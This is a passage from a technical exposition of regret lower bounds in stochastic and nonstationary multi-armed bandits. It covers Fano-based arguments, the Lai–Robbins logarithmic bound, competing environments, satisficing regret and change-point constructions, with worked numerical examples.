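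Lower-bound proofs can use this relation if they account for the regret the learner incurs to gain information, as Huh and colleagues did for actions that are informative but have high regret. In *A Novel General Framework for Sharp Lower Bounds in Succinct Stochastic Bandits*, Zeng and Honorio (2025) use an information–regret trade-off to derive minimax lower bounds for linear bandits whose unknown vector has a simple structure. For vectors with few non-zero entries, their method improves on a 2020 lower bound by Hao and colleagues.

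## When can a learner have low regret without identifying the environment?

Suppose arm 1 has mean 0.5 in each of two environments, while arm 2 has mean 0.1 in one and 0.4 in the other. A learner that always plays arm 1 has zero regret in both. Its transcript also has the same distribution in both, so a guess at the environment is right only half the time.

The separation condition fails here at every positive level of regret, because the same action is best in both environments. Low regret can reveal only what a good action depends on, so the hidden index in a Fano proof should label the best arm and not the whole environment. For example, the family with 64 arms grows to 640 environments if each environment has ten versions that differ only in how far the other arms fall below 0, but $\log64$ is still the right denominator. A learner that is told which arm is best receives 4.16 nats and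 can play with zero regret. With $\log640$ in the denominator, the formula would wrongly give a regret of at least $0.25\,T\Delta$.

### A gap that does not shrink

The minimax proofs choose a gap near $\sqrt{K/T}$, so the environments get harder as $T$ grows. Suppose instead that $\Delta$ is fixed. For the $K$-armed family, the pull-count version of Fano's inequality, with the earlier limit of $T\Delta^2/8$ nats on the information, gives a lower bound that is negative for large $T$. But regret never falls as the game goes on, so we can apply the bound to the first few rounds and ignore the rest. The best place to stop is after $4\log(K/2)/\Delta^2$ rounds, which gives

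$$\frac{2(\log(K/2))^2}{\Delta\log K}.$$

With 64 arms and a gap of 0.1, the regret is at least 58 after about 1,400 rounds. The null-environment argument gives a lower bound of 362 after about 11,000 rounds. Both bounds are of order $1/\Delta$ for a fixed number of arms, and neither improves if the game lasts a million rounds.

A learner that knows the family can keep its regret bounded. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet, 2013) gives a simple policy for two arms when the learner knows the best mean and the gap $\Delta$. The policy plays the arm with the higher average if that average is above the midpoint between the two means. Otherwise it plays each arm once and checks again. After $n$ pulls, the bad arm's average is above the midpoint with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/8}$, and these probabilities add up to at most $8/\Delta^2$ over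 all $n$. The same bound applies to the good arm's average falling below the midpoint, so the total regret is at most $\Delta+16/\Delta$. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 160. No policy can do better than order $1/\Delta$, and a similar policy keeps the regret bounded for $K$ arms.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Most bandit algorithms do not know the best mean, and their regret in a fixed environment grows like $\log T$. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that this growth is unavoidable for any policy that performs well everywhere. Suppose that in every environment of a class, the policy's regret grows more slowly than every positive power of $T$. If the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and the means can be any real numbers, the policy must pull each suboptimal arm $a$ at least about $2\log T/\Delta_a^2$ times. The regret is then at least about

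$$\sum_{a:\Delta_a>0}\frac{2\log T}{\Delta_a}.$$

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, prove this in a few lines by comparing two environments. Let $\nu$ be the true environment and $a$ a suboptimal arm. In the alternative $\nu'$, raise the mean of arm $a$ just above the best mean and leave the other arms alone. The divergence decomposition and data processing, applied to the fraction $N_a/T$, give

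$$\mathbb E_\nu[N_a]\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu_a\,\|\,\nu'_a)\;\ge\;\left(1-\frac{\mathbb E_\nu[N_a]}T\right)\log\frac{T}{T-\mathbb E_{\nu'}[N_a]}-\log2.$$

Arm $a$ is best in $\nu'$, so $T-\mathbb E_{\nu'}[N_a]$ is the expected number of wrong pulls in $\nu'$. By assumption, this number is below $T^\alpha$ for any $\alpha>0$ once $T$ is large. In $\nu$, the fraction $\mathbb E_\nu[N_a]/T$ goes to zero. The right side is therefore at least about $(1-\alpha)\log T$, and $\alpha$ can be as small as we like. The divergence on the left approaches $\Delta_a^2/2$ as the raised mean approaches the best mean in $\nu$.

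The policy needs this much evidence because its regret in $\nu'$ stays low only if it very rarely overlooks arm $a$ there. Reducing the probability of that mistake to about $1/T$ takes $\log T$ nats of evidence, which in $\nu$ can come only from pulls of arm $a$. With a gap of 0.1, the formula gives about 2,760 pulls in a million rounds and a regret of 276.

However, the theorem concerns the limit of large $T$. Chi proves the Gaussian case with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, and one step of that proof holds for every $T$:

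$$\mathbb E_\nu[N_a]\ge\frac1{2\Delta_a^2}\log\frac{T\Delta_a}{4(R+R')},$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the regrets in $\nu$ and in an alternative that raises arm $a$ by $2\Delta_a$. If the two regrets add up to 1,000 in the example, this guarantees only about 160 pulls. Garivier and colleagues also prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, for a time of order $K/\Delta^2$ if the gaps are similar. In their simulation with six arms, the regret of Thompson sampling stays well below the limiting formula unless $T$ is extremely large. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, finds the same for asymptotically optimal algorithms on movie ratings, at every horizon tested.

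We cannot make the comparison with $\nu'$ in the $K$-armed family, because no environment in it has an arm with mean above $\Delta$. If a different arm is best, the arm the learner thought best must have mean 0, and the learner will notice this by playing it. A policy with bounded regret exists for this family, so a uniform prior over it cannot produce a $\log T$ lower bound.

*Crush Optimism with Pessimism* (Jun and Zhang, 2020) makes this distinction for any finite family. It calls an environment *competing* if the true best arm has the same mean there but some other arm is better. Playing the true best arm can never rule out a competing environment, so the learner must also play other arms and incur regret. If there are no competing environments, playing the best arm provides all the evidence the learner needs, and its regret can stay bounded. Otherwise, the regret of a policy that performs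 well in every member of the family must grow like $c\log T$, where $c$ is the smallest regret needed to gather one nat of evidence against every competing environment.

Exploration can add little regret even in a large family of environments. Jun and Zhang give an example in which a few extra arms encode the best arm's number in binary. With 1,024 ordinary arms, ten extra arms are enough for the learner to rule out the competing environments without testing all the ordinary arms.

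Knowing the gap is not enough to avoid the logarithm. Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, describe a company that decides each week whether to buy a new form of advertising. It knows how much it earns without the adverts. Suppose the adverts add either $\Delta$ or $-\Delta$ to weekly earnings, with noise. If they are profitable, the company keeps buying them and becomes ever more certain that it should. If they lose money, it has to stop, and then it learns nothing more. Bubeck and colleagues prove that in one of these two environments, the regret of any policy is at least

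$$\frac{\log(T\Delta^2/2)}{4\Delta}.$$

The average under a uniform prior is at least half of this, so a prior on just two environments can give a logarithmic lower bound. Lattimore and Munos show that if the regret stays bounded when the adverts are profitable, it must grow like $\log T$ when they are not.

We cannot derive this growth from Fano's inequality, because the index of the environment has only $\log2\approx0.69$ nats of entropy. Once the company can guess the index with a 1% chance of error, at most 0.06 nats remain. Reducing the error to one in a million takes about three times as much evidence, measured by log-likelihood, but adds almost nothing to the mutual information. To get a factor of $\log T$ from Fano's inequality, we need a family of environments whose size grows with $T$.

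### Settling for good enough

Many learners need only an acceptable arm, not the best one. The operator of a cloud service may want 99% of requests to meet a time limit, and a shop may want its shelves stocked 95% of the time. Herbert Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing* in 1956. If $S$ is the lowest acceptable mean reward, the *satisficing regret* is

$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{t=1}^T\max\{S-\mu_{A_t},0\}\right].$$

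Pulling an arm with mean at least $S$ adds no regret, even if another arm is much better. If several arms meet this threshold, the learner never has to find out which is best.

In a stationary environment with at least one arm above $S$, the satisficing regret can stay bounded as $T$ grows. Michel and colleagues' SIMPLE-SAT algorithm plays the arm with the highest average if that average is at least $S$, and otherwise picks an arm at random. Suppose a bad arm has mean $S-\Delta$ and a good arm has mean $S+\Delta$. After $n$ pulls, each arm's average is on the wrong side of $S$ with probability at most $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. For each arm, these probabilities sum to at most $2/\Delta^2$ over all $n \ge 1$. With two arms and $\Delta=0.1$, the regret is at most about 40 for every $T$. SIMPLE-SAT uses the threshold the way the policy of Bubeck and colleagues uses the known best mean.

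Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) point out in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* that exploring first and then committing to one arm does not work, because even a fixed 1% chance of committing to a bad arm makes the expected regret grow in proportion to $T$. The learner has to keep testing the arm it plays. Their algorithm, SELECT, runs an ordinary bandit algorithm for a while and picks a random arm from the ones it played. It pulls this arm a set number of times, then keeps playing it until a lower confidence bound on its mean falls below the threshold $S$, at which point it starts again.

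The regret bound for SELECT depends on how far the best arm is above $S$, but not on how far the bad arms are below it. This matters when the arms form a continuum, since some may be just below $S$. For $K$ arms, Feng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $K$ divided by the best arm's margin above $S$. Like the other fixed-gap bounds, it does not grow with $T$.

### When the good arm can change

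These guarantees depend on stationarity. Suppose that $T$ is a million and that two arms, with means $S+0.1$ and $S-0.1$, swap means halfway through. By then SIMPLE-SAT has collected half a million rewards with mean $S+0.1$ from the first arm, so the arm's average stays above $S$ until almost the end. The algorithm keeps playing it and ends with a regret of about 50,000.

Zhang and colleagues study environments with $L$ stationary segments, with at least one arm above $S$ in each. A learner that knew when the changes happen could restart a stationary algorithm each time, and its regret would be of order $L$ for fixed gaps. If it does not know, they prove that the worst-case regret is at least of order

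$$\frac{L}{\Delta}\log\frac{\Delta^2T}{L}$$

for $L\ge2$ and $\Delta^2T\ge13L$. Two arms with means $S\pm\Delta$ that swap at every change are enough for the proof. A single change at an unknown time is therefore enough to make bounded regret impossible.

The algorithm plays a favourite arm until recent rewards show that it has fallen below $S$. It checks the averages of the last 1, 2, 4, 8, … rewards, so that high rewards from long ago don't mask a recent decline. When it has no favourite, it rotates through the arms until recent rewards show that one is above $S$. Each decision takes on the order of $\log T/\Delta^2$ pulls, so the regret for the two-armed family is of order $L\log T/\Delta$. This matches the lower bound up to constants if $\Delta$ is fixed and $L$ is at most, say, $\sqrt T$.

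In the stationary template, a wrong guess at the environment adds regret proportional to $T$, because two environments call for different actions in every round. Two changing environments may call for different actions in only a few rounds, and with many segments they can be identical except around a single change. A learner can then have low regret in both, so a bound based on identifying the whole environment reflects the regret from one change instead of $L$.

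The solution is to treat the changes separately. Let $U$ be the hidden position of one change, uniform over $n$ possibilities, and let $B$ describe all the others, independently of $U$. *Conditional Fano* lets the guesser see $B$ after the game:

$$\Pr(\hat U\ne U)\ge1-\frac{I(U;H\mid B)+\log2}{\log n}.$$

Here $I(U;H\mid B)$ is the information the transcript gives about $U$ to someone who already knows $B$. Zhang and colleagues call $B$ a *post-interaction reference*. Unlike the reference laws in earlier proofs, $B$ is part of the environment, and the learner never sees it during play. Zhang and colleagues bound the regret around each change and add up the results. Assouad's method does the same with signs, which take two values, whereas each coordinate here has $n$ possible values.

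### Hidden windows

For an odd $L\ge3$, Zhang and colleagues divide the game into $(L-1)/2$ blocks. In each block, arm 1 is good and arm 2 is bad except during one hidden window of $l$ rounds, when they swap. The window is equally likely to be in any of $n$ non-overlapping places. The arms swap at the start of each window and swap back at the end, so there are $L$ segments in total.

Two environments that differ only in the position of one window disagree for $2l$ rounds. In each of those rounds, both arms' means differ by $2\Delta$, so the reward contributes $2\Delta^2$ nats whichever arm the learner plays. The divergence between the transcript laws is exactly $4\Delta^2l$ for every policy. Hence

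$$\Pr(\text{wrong guess})\ge1-\frac{4\Delta^2l+\log2}{\log n}.$$

With $l\approx\log n/(16\Delta^2)$ and $n$ at least about 16, the probability of error is at least one half.

The guess is the window in which the learner played arm 2 most often. Suppose it made $w$ wrong pulls in the block. If $w\le l/4$, it played arm 2 at least $3l/4$ times in the true window and at most $l/4$ times in any other, so the guess is right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the expected number of wrong pulls is at least $l/8$. A closer count improves this by a factor of four. For a false window to have as many pulls of arm 2 as the true one, the wrong pulls in the two windows must add up to at least $l$. The expected regret in the block is therefore at least

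$$\frac{l\Delta}2\approx\frac{\log n}{32\Delta}.$$

The windows must fit into a block of $2T/(L-1)$ rounds, so their number $n$ can be of order $\Delta^2T/L$, up to a logarithmic factor. Summing the regret bounds over the blocks gives the stated rate. For $L=3$, a gap parameter $\Delta$ of 0.1 and a million rounds, the block holds 16,000 windows of 61 rounds each, and the regret is at least 3. With a trillion rounds, the windows are 142 rounds long and the regret is at least 7.

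The logarithm comes from the number of windows in which the learner could raise a false alarm. With $n$ such windows, a learner that switches arms after a few bad rewards will often switch because of noise alone. A more cautious learner needs about $\log n$ nats of evidence before it switches, and it loses rewards in the true window while it gathers that evidence.

The guess does not use $B$. Since $B$ is independent of $U$, we have $I(U;H)\le I(U;H\mid B)$, so applying the ordinary Fano inequality to one block at a time gives the same result. Revealing $B$ makes the information easier to calculate, but the essential step is to identify one window instead of the whole environment.

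### A single change point

With $L=2$, there is only one change, so there is no short window to hide. If the change comes at $\tau$ in one environment and $\tau'$ in another, the two differ in every round between, and the divergence is $2\Delta^2|\tau-\tau'|$. For $\Delta=0.1$, a million rounds, and change points spread over the whole game, the average divergence over pairs is about 6,700 nats. The position of the change has at most 13.8 nats of entropy, so the average divergence is useless as a bound on the mutual information in Fano's inequality.

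Zhang and colleagues therefore bound the information by the regret itself. Given the record so far and the arm the learner picks next, let $p$ be the probability that this arm is currently bad. The reward depends on the change point only through whether the arm is good or bad now, and it adds at most

$$4\Delta^2p(1-p)\le4\Delta^2p$$

nats. The values of $p$ add up, on average, to the expected number of wrong pulls. Each wrong pull costs $\Delta$, so if $R$ is the average regret under the prior, then

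$$I(U;H)\le4\Delta R.$$

It remains to show that the transcript must contain a lot of information. Place $n$ candidate change points $l$ rounds apart. After the game, the guesser looks at the $l$ rounds that follow each candidate. The learner must have played one of the two arms in at least half of them, and the average reward of that arm shows whether the swap had happened. The guesser names the first candidate after which it had. The learner cannot avoid leaving this evidence, because both arms' means change. If $l$ is about $8\log n/\Delta^2$, the guess is wrong with probability at most $2/n$. (Zhang and colleagues use a separate guess for each arm and choose between them with a coin flip, which gives a larger error but the same rate.)

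Fano's inequality now gives a lower bound on the information, and so on the regret:

$$R\ge\frac{(1-2/n)\log n-\log2}{4\Delta}.$$

The example with a million rounds allows 229 candidates, and the regret is at least about 12. With a trillion rounds, the regret is at least 43. For more segments, the same argument applies to blocks with one change each, so this proof covers every $L\ge2$. The proof reverses the usual reduction, since the guess succeeds for every policy and the learner must incur regret to get the information that makes it succeed.

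Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether a pairwise comparison could prove such bounds, because the divergence depends on how long two environments disagree and not on the regret in those rounds. For one change point, a local version of the Lai–Robbins argument works. Suppose the regret is at most $R$ in every environment. If the change comes in the last round, the learner makes at most $R/\Delta$ wrong pulls on average. So for some window of $l$ rounds, the probability that it plays the other arm in more than half of the window is at most of order $R/(\Delta T)$. If the change comes at the start of that window instead, the divergence between the two environments up to the end of the window is $2\Delta^2l$. By data processing, if $l$ is a small constant times $\log(\Delta T/R)/\Delta^2$, the learner plays the other arm in more than half of the window with probability at most one half.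 Its regret is therefore at least of order $\log(\Delta T/R)/\Delta$, which gives the same rate.

### When bounded regret returns

Zhang and colleagues identify a case in which changes do not cause this harm. One arm's mean must stay above $S$ throughout, and no arm's mean may fall from acceptable to unacceptable. Means may still rise, or fall without crossing $S$, any number of times. SIMPLE-SAT then has a regret bound that depends on the gaps and the number of arms, but not on $T$ or $L$.

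The stationary proof carries over almost unchanged. All of an arm's unacceptable rounds come before its acceptable ones, so a bad arm's average never includes rewards from when it was good. While an arm is bad, its average exceeds $S$ for only a bounded number of pulls. The arm that always stays above $S$ limits the number of rounds in which every arm looks bad. Under these conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary, the learner can settle on a good arm without finding out when the others changed.
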